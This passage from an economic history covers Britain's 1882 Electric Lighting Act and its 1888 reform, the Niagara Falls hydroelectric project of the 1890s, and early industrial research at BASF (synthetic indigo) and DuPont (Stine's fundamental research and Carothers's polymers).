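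### What the clause cost a company

Rayleigh's best argument was that a new company would start small and go back to investors as demand increased. Late in the company's term, investors would refuse, because the council would soon take whatever they paid for.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose the council's price will be *L* pounds less than the business is really worth. To make good the loss, the company has to set aside a sum *A* from its income every year for the *n* years that remain. At an interest rate *r*,

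*A* = *Lr* / ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1)

A company that spent £100,000 and expected to lose £80,000 at the sale would have to save about £2,500 a year for 21 years, at 4 per cent interest, to cover the loss. Under the government's original seven-year term it would have to save £10,100 a year, and under a 42-year term only £760. Investors in such companies expected about 7 to 10 per cent a year, so the 21-year term raised the return the business had to earn by roughly a quarter to a third. That was a serious burden, though perhaps not a fatal one, for a product that already cost more than gas.

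Suppose the same company wants to spend £10,000 on new mains in its fourteenth year and expects to lose the same share of it. With seven years left, it must save about £1,010 a year, more than 10 per cent of the outlay. Under a 42-year term, it would have 28 years left and need to save only £160 a year. The clause therefore burdened later additions most, and these would have included any use that nobody had thought of at the start.

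The £80,000 figure is invented and could be much too high. The seller would lose nothing on machinery that would have worn out anyway, and dynamos went out of date quickly in the 1880s. The loss would come mainly from the mains and the customers, and a company with few customers had little goodwill to lose.

### The Brush bubble

The Act also came during a stock-market boom. In *The False Start*, Kennedy and Delargy (2025) used stock-exchange yearbooks to trace the money British electrical companies raised from 1880 to 1888. In 1882, 39 ventures raised £2.2 million in cash, far more than their counterparts in any other country. Edison had raised only about £370,000 by 1886. Members of Parliament had heard of even larger sums. According to Hansard, Colonel Makins told the Commons in July 1882 that 55 companies had registered within a few weeks, with as much capital between them as London's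 gas industry had spent in 40 years. Investors had evidently not paid in most of that capital.

Nearly half of the £2.2 million went to Anglo-American Brush and the sixteen companies that bought local rights from it. Brush owned the rights outside North America to a well-regarded arc lamp system, which suited streets and stations but was too harsh for living rooms. In August 1882 its directors paid out the licensees' money to shareholders as a special dividend of 100 per cent, with bonuses for themselves. In December they disclosed bank loans and called on shareholders for more cash. Outside investors had to contribute because their shares were only part-paid, while the directors and their allies were exempt because they held fully paid shares.

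In July 1882 a Brush share with £4 paid on it sold for £28. By early 1884 a share with £8 paid on it was worth £1. The licensees found that the rights they had bought included an indoor lamp that Brush did not exclusively own and that was worse than Edison's and Swan's. By the end of 1885 all but one of the licensees had gone into liquidation. Their shareholders got back less than a tenth of their money, and their unwanted equipment went on sale at very low prices, in competition with the remaining manufacturers.

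Kennedy and Delargy think this collapse did more harm than the Act. Their evidence is strongest for the manufacturers, to which section 27 did not apply. One of them, Maxim-Weston, tried to raise £24,300 in 1883 and had to sell its shares at a 75 per cent discount. Robert Hammond, whom Kennedy and Delargy consider perhaps the best electrical engineer in Britain, wound up his company in 1885 because nobody would lend to it. Sir William Siemens, another able engineer, died in 1883, and his family moved its work on electric power to Berlin. British manufacturers ended up selling small lighting sets to rich households, hotels and ships, while American and German firms were developing electric trams to keep their generators in use through the day.

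Still, the Act discouraged the supply companies that would have built central stations and been the manufacturers' biggest customers. So the damage to manufacturing does not show that the Act was harmless. Rayleigh, who disliked the Act, gave it some credit for throwing a "wet blanket" over the speculation of 1882. He thought it did its real harm later, when labour was cheap and investors were ready again.

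### Wires over the roofs

A company could avoid the Act by running its wires from roof to roof. Councils got their power from their control of the streets, so a supplier with overhead wires did not need anyone's permission. Hammond's demonstrations led to small public supplies of this kind in Hastings, Eastbourne and Brighton. In Liverpool, two consulting engineers, Arthur Holmes and John Vaudrey, started a company in January 1883 with a nominal capital of £10,000. It served hotels, theatres and restaurants in the city centre, and did well enough to double its capital in 1887, before the law changed.

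Kennedy and Delargy conclude from these cases that a bold promoter could always get round the law, and that British investors and engineers were too timid. They may be partly right, but hardly anyone did get round it. Gordon knew of only three central stations in the country in 1886, all with overhead wires and no legal powers. He missed Liverpool, but the true number was clearly tiny. Roof wires were practical where customers were close together, but a company that relied on them had no legal protection if Parliament or a court decided to stop it.

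The law was supposed to protect the public, but the Board of Trade's safety rules were for authorised suppliers, and the suppliers actually operating were unauthorised. In March 1888 a peer complained that companies were running cables over everybody's house without consent and that no Act settled whether they had the right to do so.

### The amendment of 1888

Gordon says that companies obtained 55 provisional orders in 1883, but that by 1886 only one was still in force, and its holder had done nothing with it. That year the Lords considered three reform bills. Rayleigh's bill removed compulsory purchase. Another extended the term before purchase to 41 years and made councils pay for the company as a working business, with its customers and profits. The government's own bill only extended the term, to about 30 years. A select committee amended the government's bill, but the ministry fell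 and the bill lapsed when Parliament was dissolved.

Lord Thurlow, who had been in the electricity business for five years, tried again in 1887. The Lords passed his bill, but it did not become law, and he brought it back in March 1888. The government said it already had too many bills of its own to add one on electricity, but would not block his. Sudeley's promise of 1882 therefore depended on a few interested peers who kept returning to the subject.

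The main obstacle was disagreement over whether councils should pay for goodwill when they bought out a company. Town clerks unanimously told the 1886 committee that they should not, while engineers and financiers unanimously said that they should. According to Hansard, Thurlow gave way in April 1888 because the bill could not otherwise pass the Commons, and he said that a longer term before purchase would satisfy the companies. Crawford warned that the old problem would return in the final years of the term, when a company would have to hold back investment in its business to protect itself.

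The 1888 Act let councils buy out a company after 42 years, and at ten-year intervals after that. An arbitrator now had to value the plant as ready for immediate working, not as scrap, but still could not add anything for goodwill. A company could get a going-concern price only if the council agreed to one, which the Act now allowed. Kennedy and Delargy describe the new terms as purchase of a going concern, but the debates and Gordon's account of the Act contradict this.

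Chamberlain accepted the longer term. According to Hansard, A. J. Mundella, who had also run the Board of Trade, told the Commons that the restrictions of 1882 had prevented electric lighting from developing. Salisbury conceded that Parliament might have been too cautious. But the government's spokesman in the Lords did not know whether the short term was to blame or whether companies could not match the price of gas.

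The timing of investment suggests that the term mattered. On Kennedy and Delargy's figures, supply companies founded after 1882 raised about £126,000 in the four years from 1883 to 1886, then £561,000 in 1887, when reform was in sight, and £434,000 in 1888. General prosperity does not explain the increase well, because the incomes of likely share buyers had risen throughout the decade. Fading memories of the Brush affair may have helped, but would not alone explain why the money went mostly to supply companies. Many of those companies had been waiting for the law to change.

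In return, provisional orders now required the council's consent unless the Board of Trade chose to dispense with it. The 1882 Act had not required consent. Gordon says that promoters applied for more than a hundred orders in the 1890 session and that the Board granted none without the council's written agreement. According to Hansard, when the minister was asked about this in March 1890, he denied any policy of refusing applications that lacked consent without inquiry, but confirmed that promoters had been told to produce the consent by 25 February.

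Many councils owned gasworks, which gave them a reason to oppose electric lighting companies. The council at Barrow-in-Furness claimed that nobody wanted electric light. The company had canvassed the town and found enough customers to justify a station, but the Board still refused the order. Bolton's council consulted its residents, but its circular offered them electric light at double the price of gas or more, and asked how many years they would commit to it. Several companies were soon laying cables in London, where no local authority owned a gasworks.

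### Seventeen purchases

Kennedy and Delargy also conclude that investors in the early 1880s had "badly misguided" fears of being bought out by councils. They list 17 companies that councils later bought, nearly all before 1912, and calculate the annual return each earned for its shareholders over its life. The average, weighted by capital invested, was 11.1 per cent. Only one of the 17 purchases, at Winchester, was compulsory.

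The table cannot support that conclusion because it leaves out any companies that the purchase clause deterred people from forming, as well as companies that failed without finding a buyer. Three of the 17 companies it includes were in liquidation when the councils bought them. Their returns are entered in the average as zero, though their shareholders probably lost money.

Most of the companies listed also never faced the conditions that investors had feared. At least twelve date from 1889 or later, when the term was already 42 years, and only four certainly date from before the reform. Those four earned a weighted average of about 8.8 per cent, calculated in the same way. Liverpool accounts for most of that figure, and it raised nearly all its capital from 1888 onwards. The other three, in Hammond's towns on the south coast, earned between 2.7 and 12.4 per cent.

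Most of these councils bought before they had the right to force a sale at the statutory price, since a 42-year term that began in 1889 would not end until 1931. They therefore had to offer enough to persuade the owners. Liverpool's council had the right to buy from 1900 and had agreed to pay the price of a going concern, but it grew impatient and in 1896 paid £405,000 for shares with a face value of £250,000. Winchester's company was only fourteen years old when the council took it over, so its order presumably set a much shorter term. The Board of Trade did set such terms, and confirmed in 1895 that it expected some companies to sell before they had worked for 42 years, according to Hansard.

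The table does show that by the 1890s a competent electricity company was valuable and councils would pay for one. Investors in 1883 could not have known that. They had to judge a clause that promised them only the price of used machinery, in an industry where they had just lost most of their money. The crash is enough to explain why capital disappeared at the end of 1882, but it explains much less well why supply companies still could not raise it in 1886. The Act is probably responsible for much of that later difficulty.

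Kennedy and Delargy think the lasting damage came from the role of councils, not from the 21-year term. Alternating current made it cheap to send power over long distances from large stations, but municipal suppliers stopped at the municipal boundary. In 1889 an official committee also heavily restricted Sebastian de Ferranti's plan to serve a wide area of London from one system. Newcastle was an exception because a group of related families there owned both the industry and the electricity company and wanted cheap power. Elsewhere the small districts lasted until the government created a national grid in the 1920s.

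### Franchises, a wiring code and commissions in the United States

American companies needed a franchise, a city's permission to use its streets. No national law governed franchises, so one city could try terms that another had rejected. Kennedy and Delargy think this let good systems prove themselves and spread. Thurlow told the Lords in 1888 that 120 American companies were paying dividends of 6 to 14 per cent, but he did not say how many were paying none.

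A city could improve its terms with each new franchise without waiting for legislation, but changing an existing franchise was much harder because courts treated it as a contract. Some councillors also sold their votes. Even a clear rule could fail. The peer who complained about roof wires in March 1888 praised New York for making companies put their cables underground. New York State had ordered this in 1884, but companies resisted in court for years. The city began cutting down the wires in earnest only after a series of deaths in 1889, and many streets went without electric light that winter.

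Fire insurers moved faster on wiring inside buildings. New York's insurers issued rules in 1881 and charged less for buildings that followed them. By the mid-1890s several rival codes were in use, and in 1897 insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies agreed on a single National Electrical Code. Committees revised it about every two years at first and now revise it every three. Insurers could apply a new edition at once, but cities and states that wrote the Code into law usually had to adopt each edition separately, and some fell years behind. The rules applied mainly to new work, so dangerous old wiring could stay in place.

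Britain was just as flexible on this point. An engineers' society published wiring rules in 1882 and kept revising them, and the Act let the Board of Trade issue new safety regulations for authorised suppliers at any time. Even Gordon thought most of these regulations fair. The Board could also shorten a company's term, but it could not extend the term beyond 21 years or add goodwill to the price, the two changes investors were asking for.

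In 1907, New York and Wisconsin gave commissions the power to regulate electricity companies, and other American states followed. Commissioners could examine a company's accounts, set its prices and require better service. They could also change their orders after a hearing without going back to the legislature. A company typically kept its business as long as it served the public adequately, so investors did not face a fixed date for a forced sale. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, had called for state regulation in 1898, partly because he preferred it to city ownership.

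The commissions' authority also stopped at state borders, but by the 1920s power lines crossed those borders and holding companies controlled utilities in many states at once. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island's commission could not raise the price of electricity that a local company sold to a Massachusetts utility. No federal body could set that price either until Congress passed a law in 1935.

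## Niagara Falls, 1890–1900: a power station built before its customers were known

In September 1890, workers began sinking shafts for a tunnel beneath the village of Niagara Falls, New York. The tunnel would be large enough to carry away the water from turbines producing about 120,000 horsepower. The investors, who included J. P. Morgan and William K. Vanderbilt, had not decided whether to send the power out as compressed air, as electricity or in some other way. Electricity companies in Britain knew that they were selling light, but the Niagara investors did not know who would buy most of their power.

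The investors' firm, the Cataract Construction Company, ran its first generator in April 1895. Two years later, makers of aluminium, abrasives and chemicals used about three-quarters of the power, and some of their products had not existed when the digging began.

### Mills beside the water

The project began as a plan for water mills. An older canal at Niagara supplied about 10,000 horsepower to factories on the cliff, and by 1885 it had no spare capacity. The next year Thomas Evershed, an engineer on the Erie Canal, proposed a new mill district more than a mile above the Falls. Each mill owner would let river water drop through a wheel in a deep pit and into a shared tunnel that came out below the Falls. Evershed wanted to protect the view, and he calculated that his plan would lower the water level at the crest by less than two inches.

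Stetson, the construction company's first vice-president, records the objections to the project in *The Use of the Niagara Water Power* (July 1895). Edward Atkinson argued in 1886 that cheap power alone would not bring people to Niagara. Good coal cost less than $1.50 a ton in nearby Buffalo, and the promoters needed three years to persuade investors. Stetson replied that a year of continuous steam power cost at least $24 per horsepower anywhere in the world, and he offered water power for $15. His article opened an issue of *Cassier's Magazine* that the project's officers and engineers wrote, so these figures come from people who were selling the power.

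The investors formed the Cataract Construction Company in 1889. They believed that the scheme would pay even if it only supplied water to mills, and that it would soon be worth far more as a source of power for other places.

### The competition of 1890–91

Even the latest books were too old to help with the second proposition, so Edward Dean Adams, the company's president, asked engineers directly. In June 1890 he set up the International Niagara Commission in London, with $22,000 to award in prizes. The physicist Sir William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, chaired it. About twenty engineers and manufacturers sent in plans by the deadline of 1 January 1891.

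Stetson and a colleague toured Europe in the meantime to see how others transmitted power. At Schaffhausen in Switzerland, wire ropes carried power for nearly a mile but slipped in frost. Geneva sent water under pressure through pipes. Compressed air ran more than 30,000 clocks in Paris, but the system delivered only 38 per cent of the power put into it. At Domène in the French Alps, a paper mill ran on electricity from a station four miles up a mountain, and nobody could reach the station for three months of the winter.

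The experts disagreed about how to transmit the power. George Westinghouse, whose company later built the generators, told Stetson in 1890 that only compressed air could take it to Buffalo. The preface to *Niagara Power* (Adams, 1927), the power company's official history, reports that Kelvin and Thomas Edison recommended direct current, which always flows the same way. It sums up Westinghouse's view as "alternating current, but not now". Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, so transformers can raise its voltage to reduce losses over long distances, then lower it on arrival.

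The commission did not settle the question, and one of its prizes went to a compressed-air scheme. The first important result was a turbine design by Faesch and Piccard of Geneva.

### Digging first and choosing later

The company had started the shafts three months before the plans were due. It could do so because every method of sending out power needed the same tunnel. The rock crumbled when exposed to air, so the builders had to line the whole tunnel with brick, and they did not finish the main contract until January 1893. The company lost very little by putting off the choice of method until then.

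Experiments by others supplied much of the missing evidence. In 1891 engineers transmitted about 200 horsepower by alternating current over 109 miles, from Lauffen to Frankfurt in Germany. That December the company invited competing plans for an electrical plant. In 1893 it chose alternating current, against Kelvin's advice, and ordered three 5,000-horsepower generators from Westinghouse, although engineers in 1890 had considered one or two hundred horsepower a respectable size for a machine.

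The turbines were large mainly to reduce the amount of rock that had to be dug out. They sat about 140 feet below ground, and Clemens Herschel, the company's hydraulic engineer, explained in Cassier's Magazine that larger wheels needed less digging for each horsepower.

### Room to grow

The company built the tunnel at full size but most of the rest in stages. It first dug a 140-foot pit for the turbines, which it planned to extend to about 400 feet, and put up a power house that it could lengthen in the same way. The switchboard served five generators, and engineers could repeat the design for each further group of five. The line to Buffalo ran at 11,000 volts, but engineers could reconnect its transformers to run at twice that voltage, according to American Electrician's *Electricity at Niagara Falls*, a survey of the plant in 1897.

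The company and its allies also acquired about 1,200 acres around the station. They laid a freight railway to the main lines and built a village, Echota, with houses for about fifty families. The land was useful whether the company sold water or electricity, since a factory there could take either. One of the first tenants, a paper company, followed Evershed's original plan. It had its own pit and turbines, and used the power company's tunnel only as a drain.

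The spare capacity was expensive. The project's capital had reached roughly $6 million by the time power first went to Buffalo in November 1896, according to the magazine Financial History (2024). Interest at 5 per cent would come to $300,000 a year. A newspaper of the time, quoted in Kowsky and Wachadlo's *Historic Preservation Industrial Reconnaissance Survey* (2007), put the price at the Falls at $20 per horsepower, presumably for a year. At that price the company would have had to sell 15,000 horsepower, the entire output of its first three generators, to cover the interest alone, but in 1897 it was selling about half that amount.

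### Who came

The table's 1895 contracts come from S. Dana Greene of General Electric in *Cassier's Magazine*, and its 1897 loads come from *American Electrician*. The last column shows which customers appear in the contents list of *The Niagara Falls Electrical Handbook* (1904), a guide for visiting engineers from the American Institute of Electrical Engineers.

| Customer | Use | 1895 contract (hp) | 1897 load (hp) | In 1904 guide |
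|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh Reduction Company | Aluminium | 2,000 | 3,500 | No |
| Carborundum Company | Abrasives | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Acetylene Light, Heat and Power | Calcium carbide | – | 1,000, rising to 5,000 | Yes, as Union Carbide |
| Niagara Electro-Chemical | Sodium | – | 400 | Yes |
| Cataract Power and Conduit | Buffalo streetcars | – | 1,000 | Yes |
| Buffalo and Niagara Falls Electric Light and Power | Lighting in Niagara Falls | – | 650 | Yes |
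| Water works and an ice company | Local services | – | 95 | Water works only |
| Mathieson Alkali | Caustic soda and bleach | – | 2,000 expected | Yes, as Castner |
| Albright and Wilson | Phosphorus | – | 200 expected | No |
| Chemical Construction Company | Chemicals | – | 500 expected | No |
| Buffalo grain elevators | Lifting grain | – | 500 expected | Not named |

The loads for 1897 total 7,645 horsepower, and the four electrochemical firms account for 5,900 of it. The total includes the carbide works at its old load, although the works had just shut down to expand. If every firm then building or expanding had taken the power it planned to, the total would have been 14,845 horsepower, almost exactly what the first three generators could supply.

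A customer missing from the 1904 list had not necessarily left. The list omits Albright and Wilson's phosphorus and chlorate works, but Kowsky and Wachadlo quote a chemist there who recalled that the chlorate plant was running again by late 1903 after a fire. The list also shows a wider mix of trades. Of the sixteen local customers named, about half used electric furnaces or electrolysis (splitting a compound with an electric current). The others included makers of breakfast cereal, railway switches, and hooks and eyes.

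Factories did come to the Falls, as Evershed had hoped, but nearly all of them bought electricity instead of water. Buffalo, the obvious market for transmitted power, took only 1,000 horsepower in 1897. Financial History describes how the city's officials had argued over rates, over their right to revoke the company's terms and over whether to make it bury its wires. Then the cables on the last 4,000 feet, which ran along the Erie Canal, broke down so often that the local distributor hesitated to sign up more customers. Price was probably not the obstacle. The newspaper put Niagara power at $25 per horsepower in Buffalo, while Greene estimated that a large, efficient steam plant there cost $51 for a year of continuous running.

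Kelvin and Edison's advice to use direct current was also better than it looks. Aluminium, sodium and streetcars all needed direct current, and about two-thirds of the 1897 load went through machines that converted alternating current to direct. The aluminium works paid for 3,500 horsepower and got 3,000 after conversion, a loss of about a seventh. At its second Niagara factory, the firm bought direct current from the rival canal company, which generated it at the foot of the cliff. Still, alternating current could supply all of these customers, despite the conversion losses, and also reach Buffalo, which direct current could not have done economically at the time.

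### Was electrochemistry a surprise?

Adams later wrote that two movements, unknown to each other, had happened to meet just when each needed the other, but the dates only partly support this.

The use of electricity to extract metals was already known. In 1877 Sir William Siemens, an engineer who had visited Niagara the year before, told the Iron and Steel Institute in Britain that current from the Falls could drive motors, light lamps or separate metals from their compounds. Charles Martin Hall discovered his process for making aluminium by electrolysis in 1886, three years before the investors formed their company. The owners of Hall's process approached Adams before any power flowed. According to Financial History, they proposed a factory at Niagara and asked for all the electricity he could provide.

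The other early products are better evidence that the station's uses were unforeseen. Edward Acheson first made carborundum in 1891, after work on the tunnel had begun, by heating clay and powdered coke with an electric current. Thomas Willson found a practical way to make calcium carbide in an electric furnace in 1892. No survey of customers in 1889 could have included either product, yet in 1897 the two accounted for more than a quarter of the load. Lewis Stillwell, a Westinghouse engineer, listed electrolysis and heating among the expected uses alongside Stetson in 1895, but by then the power company had signed its contracts with the aluminium and carborundum makers.

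Even the company's experts underestimated how far such firms would move for cheap power. Théodore Turrettini, a member of the commission, wrote in the same magazine that "factories will not come to the source of power". He was generalising from Swiss towns, where companies had offered power by wire rope but attracted few customers. Siemens had made a similar mistake in 1877, when he assumed that a district with no minerals could not attract industry.

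Atkinson, Siemens and Turrettini were probably right about ordinary factories. Devine's figures show that energy was a very small part of their costs, so a textile manufacturer had little reason to move to Niagara. But the commission's secretary, William Unwin, pointed out that for the new industries power was "virtually the raw material". A planner in 1890 could have looked for buyers by ranking trades by the share of their spending that went on power. Hall's company would have been near the top of that list, though carborundum could not have been on it.

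### Twenty-five cycles

The company's least reversible decision was the frequency of its current, which is the number of complete cycles per second. In a generator with *P* magnetic poles turning *N* times a minute, the frequency is

*f* = *PN* / 120

The turbine plans had already fixed the speed at 250 revolutions per minute, so the engineers could choose only among a few frequencies. Benjamin Lamme, one of Westinghouse's designers, later recalled that the power company's consultant, George Forbes, wanted eight poles, which would give 16⅔ cycles per second, while Westinghouse wanted sixteen, which would give 33⅓. They compromised on twelve poles and 25 cycles. Sixty cycles, the later American standard, was impossible at that speed because it would have needed 28.8 poles.

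A low frequency suited large motors and the machines that converted alternating current to direct, but it made some lamps flicker. Stillwell accepted this because he expected lighting to remain a small part of the load for many years, "and perhaps for all time". He was right about the early years, since lighting took less than 9 per cent of the power in 1897. The local lighting company's equipment was built for 125 cycles, so the company used Niagara current to run two motors that turned its old generators. This wasted some power, but power was so cheap that replacing the equipment would not have paid.

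Stillwell also thought the company could add some higher-frequency generators once lighting became important enough, but it never did. Generators can share a load only if they run at the same frequency, and customers had bought motors and converters to match the first machines. The second power house, which the company began in 1899, therefore also generated power at 25 cycles. Other firms, including a subsidiary, built three large stations on the Canadian side over the next few years and used the same frequency. Ontario's public electricity system bought its first power from one of those stations and supplied homes across the south of the province at that frequency.

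Most of North America settled on 60 cycles. In 1949 Ontario's public utility began converting its roughly one million customers from 25 cycles, and spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars altering or replacing their motors and appliances. A few factories around Niagara were still using 25-cycle current in the early 2000s.

The choice of frequency was reasonable in 1893, when the United States had no standard and 60-cycle converters worked badly. The company could lease its land one plot at a time and order generators as customers signed, but everyone connected to the same wires had to use the same frequency. Changing it would have been cheapest before 1900, when the company had only about a dozen customers, but hardly any of them had a reason to ask for it then.

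## Research laboratories at BASF and DuPont, 1880–1950

The Niagara investors knew that they would be selling power, but a firm that hires research chemists may not know what it will sell. It also can't recover the money it spends on salaries, whereas it could resell land or turbines. The German dye maker BASF spent 17 years looking for a cheap way to make indigo, a blue dye with customers all over the world. DuPont, an American explosives and chemicals company, hired Wallace Carothers in 1928 to study how very large molecules form. It did not ask him for a product, but his research led to nylon, and nylon stockings were on sale by 1940.

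### The patent law of 1877

Germany passed its first national patent law in 1877. According to ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008), which draws on the historian Johann Peter Murmann, the dye industry lobbied for a special clause that allowed patents on processes for making chemicals, medicines and foods, but not on the products themselves. A firm could patent its way of making a red dye, but a rival could sell the same dye if it found another way to make it.

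The clause made chemists more valuable because a copyist now needed a new process, and a firm that wanted to keep copyists out had to find the alternative processes first. Murmann says this led dye firms to hire chemists to search for new dyes and methods. In time the leading firms turned to what he calls "carpet patenting", covering a whole field with patents.

Abelshauser, von Hippel and colleagues (2004) relate in *German Industry and Global Enterprise* that BASF's founder, Friedrich Engelhorn, once tried to obtain a better dye process from a London competitor by industrial espionage. When that failed, he bought processes from a French chemist, and in 1868 he hired the chemist Heinrich Caro, who had spent years in the Manchester dye trade. BASF calls Caro its first head of research. But Homburg (1992), in *The emergence of research laboratories in the dyestuffs industry, 1870–1900*, warns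 against assuming that such appointments were research posts, because most university chemists in industry were managers, works chemists or analysts. He finds that the larger German dye firms set up separate research organisations between 1877 and 1883.

Those dates fit the patent law well, but the law cannot be the whole explanation. German universities were also training many chemists, and competition in dyes was fierce. Swiss dye firms built up research too, before Swiss law began protecting chemical processes in 1907.

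By 1887 BASF had 18 small laboratories, some of them in sheds, and it began a central one that year. It obtained 60 German patents from its research between 1877 and 1888, and filed 468 applications between 1889 and 1900. Part of this increase comes from comparing patents with applications, which always outnumber them, and part comes from changes in the law. In 1889 Germany's highest court made it easier to patent a routine reaction if the resulting dye was valuable, and a revised Act of 1891 extended a process patent to whatever the process directly produced.

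The new laboratories had little freedom. August Bernthsen, who ran BASF's central laboratory, recalled wanting to learn from the works what the business needed. According to Homburg's notes, Bernthsen's superiors told him to study competitors' patent applications instead.

### Seventeen years of indigo

BASF's managers had good reason to think a factory could replace a dye crop. In 1869 the company had bought a process for making alizarin, the red dye in madder root. The process was too expensive, but Caro found a cheaper one after he left a dish heating too long. The first 230 kilograms sold at 270 marks a kilogram, when natural madder red cost 60. Larger plants eventually brought the price down to 9 marks, according to Meile der Innovationen's *1869 Alizarin 1890 Indigo 1901 Indanthrene 1913 Ammonia synthesis*, a local history of industry around Mannheim.

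Indigo looked like the same opportunity on a larger scale, since uniforms and work clothes used great quantities of it. When the Munich chemist Adolf von Baeyer applied for a patent on a synthesis in 1880, BASF secured the rights. His method started from cinnamic acid, which was expensive. In April 1881 the company began selling "Little Indigo", an intermediate that printers could turn into the dye on the cloth itself. Few bought it, and BASF stopped production after three years.

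A second Baeyer process made indigo from acetone and a chemical derived from toluene, a liquid found in coal tar. It worked in the laboratory, but the world's coal tar did not contain enough toluene to make as much indigo as the crop supplied, and toluene had other buyers. BASF gave up this route too after years of trials.

In 1890 Karl Heumann, a professor in Zurich, published a method that began with aniline, which BASF made in bulk. He turned it into a compound called phenylglycine and melted that with alkali to get indoxyl. Air then converts indoxyl into indigo:

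2C₈H₇NO + O₂ → C₁₆H₁₀N₂O₂ + 2H₂O

The company also made the other ingredients, but it halted the work because the yield was far too low. Heumann then found that the yield rose sharply if the phenylglycine carried an extra acid group. A 1918 handbook reproduced by Coloriasto (2025) cites Heumann's papers on both routes from the same 1890 volume of a German chemical journal. ChemistryViews' *Who Was the First to Synthesize This Molecule?* dates the second route to 1897, but that is the year of the factory.

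The modified compound could be made from naphthalene, which was cheap and abundant in coal tar. BASF's chemists had to oxidise the naphthalene to phthalic acid. According to BASF, a thermometer broke in the reaction vessel, and the spilled mercury proved to be an excellent catalyst, speeding up the reaction without being used up. The story may have been embellished, but the chemists did use mercury as the catalyst.

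Two other BASF projects also helped make indigo affordable. In 1888 Rudolf Knietsch developed a cheaper way to make concentrated sulphuric acid, because the alizarin works needed more of it, and also found how to liquefy chlorine. Indigo production needed large amounts of both chemicals. BASF had funded neither project as indigo research, so a history of the indigo budget alone would leave them out.

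"Indigo Pure BASF" went on sale in July 1897. The usual figure for the cost is 18 million gold marks, which BASF's *Who we are* describes as more than the company's share capital at the time. BASF's total sales in 1904 were about 51 million marks. The company calls the sum "investment", so it probably includes the indigo factory as well as the research. If so, BASF spent much of the money after its chemists had a working process, and risked far less than 18 million marks on the failed routes.

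The Chemical Engineer's *Old King Coal Part 4* says that synthetic indigo was at first only slightly cheaper than the natural dye. Even so, output of natural indigo fell from 19,000 tonnes in 1900 to 1,000 tonnes by 1914, which ruined planters and growers in India.

BASF's managers could not predict which route to synthetic indigo would work, but they could always judge a route against the market. They knew roughly how much indigo the world bought and at what price, so they could stop paying for any process that was too expensive to compete. They did this at least three times. However, a route they rejected could still succeed later. In 1901 Johannes Pfleger, a chemist at another German firm, added sodium amide to Heumann's first melt, which BASF had shelved, and the yield became excellent. The rival dye maker Hoechst adopted the process, and it became the standard way to make indigo.

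BASF also did not foresee how demand for indigo would change. In 1901 its chemist René Bohn discovered indanthrene, a blue dye that resisted washing and light much better than indigo and gradually displaced it. By the 1960s the company was ready to stop making indigo. Then blue jeans became fashionable in Europe, and customers wanted indigo because it faded.

### DuPont's argument about measuring research

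DuPont's Eastern Laboratory, founded in 1902, worked only on high explosives, while its Experimental Station, founded in 1903, served the whole company. Hounshell (1998), in *Measuring the Return on Investment in R&D*, describes how executives argued for years over which model was better.

Pierre du Pont, who supervised the Experimental Station in 1907 and 1908, wanted it always to be running some investigations that might take several years but would be very profitable if they succeeded. He thought this would give the company a permanent body of trained researchers, whatever the results. Hamilton Barksdale, the executive behind the Eastern Laboratory, wanted quick results and persuaded the company to ask both laboratories what they had added to profits over three years.

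The Eastern Laboratory reported a return of about three dollars for each dollar spent. Its director compared the gains from only four projects with the cost of the whole laboratory, including its failed projects. Irénée du Pont, by then in charge of the Experimental Station, could not produce a comparable figure and said that three years was too short a time.

The research soon brought DuPont an unexpected benefit. The government won an antitrust case against the company in 1912 and made it transfer two-thirds of its explosives capacity to two new companies. But the Army and Navy valued DuPont's research on smokeless powder and argued that it should keep all its military plants. After the First World War began in 1914, DuPont made enormous profits. Hounshell counts these profits as a benefit of the research, which seems right, though their size depended on a war the researchers could not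 have predicted.

DuPont was otherwise strict about financial returns. Its executive Donaldson Brown developed a formula for return on investment that became standard in accounting textbooks, and the company normally expected a new plant to earn 15 per cent. It used its wartime profits to diversify into dyes, rayon, lacquers and plastics, mostly by buying other firms.

### Stine's proposal

Charles Stine, the head of DuPont's central chemical department, sent the executive committee a short memorandum in December 1926 asking for money for "pure science". He argued that published discoveries would bring the company prestige, that interesting work would help it recruit good chemists, and that it could trade results with other laboratories. He added that practical uses might follow, but he thought the first three reasons were enough.

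The committee deferred its decision and asked for a more definite plan. Some in the company doubted that an industrial firm should do work that universities already did. Elmer Bolton, who directed research in the dyestuffs department, believed that research should begin with a practical aim.

The second version of Stine's proposal, in March 1927, renamed the work "fundamental research" and tied it more closely to the business. He argued that DuPont's plants depended on processes nobody fully understood, and that university chemists were not filling the gaps quickly enough. He proposed research in a few broad fields, including catalysis and polymerisation, the joining of small molecules into very large ones. Rayon, film and lacquers all consisted of such large molecules, so anything DuPont learned about them was likely to matter to some part of the company. The committee gave him about $25,000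 a month and a new laboratory, which other chemists nicknamed Purity Hall.

Stine first tried to hire well-known professors, but they would not leave their universities. He then turned to younger people, including Carothers, a 31-year-old instructor at Harvard. Carothers refused at first. He worried about losing his freedom, and he warned the company that his spells of depression might be a greater handicap in industry. DuPont's recruiters persisted, and he started in February 1928.

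### Carothers and the long molecules

Chemists then disagreed about what rubber, silk and cellulose were. Many thought they were clusters of small molecules held together by some special force. Hermann Staudinger in Germany argued that they were single long chains held together by ordinary chemical bonds. Carothers proposed to settle the question by building such chains himself, one known reaction at a time.

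He started with two kinds of molecule, an acid and an alcohol, each with a reactive group at both ends. When an acid group meets an alcohol group, they form an ester and release water. The joined molecule still has a free group at each end, so it can react repeatedly to form a polyester.

Suppose there are equal numbers of acid and alcohol groups, and a fraction *p* of them has reacted. Each new bond reduces the number of separate molecules by one, so of *N* molecules at the start, *N*(1 − *p*) are left. The average chain therefore contains

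*X* = 1 / (1 − *p*)

of the original molecules. At 95 per cent completion that is only 20, but at 99 per cent it is 100. Nearly all the growth comes at the very end of the reaction, when the water left in the vessel is breaking bonds as fast as new ones form. For two years Carothers's chains stopped at molecular weights of about 5,000 or 6,000. His group then began using a molecular still, an apparatus that removed the last traces of water under high vacuum.

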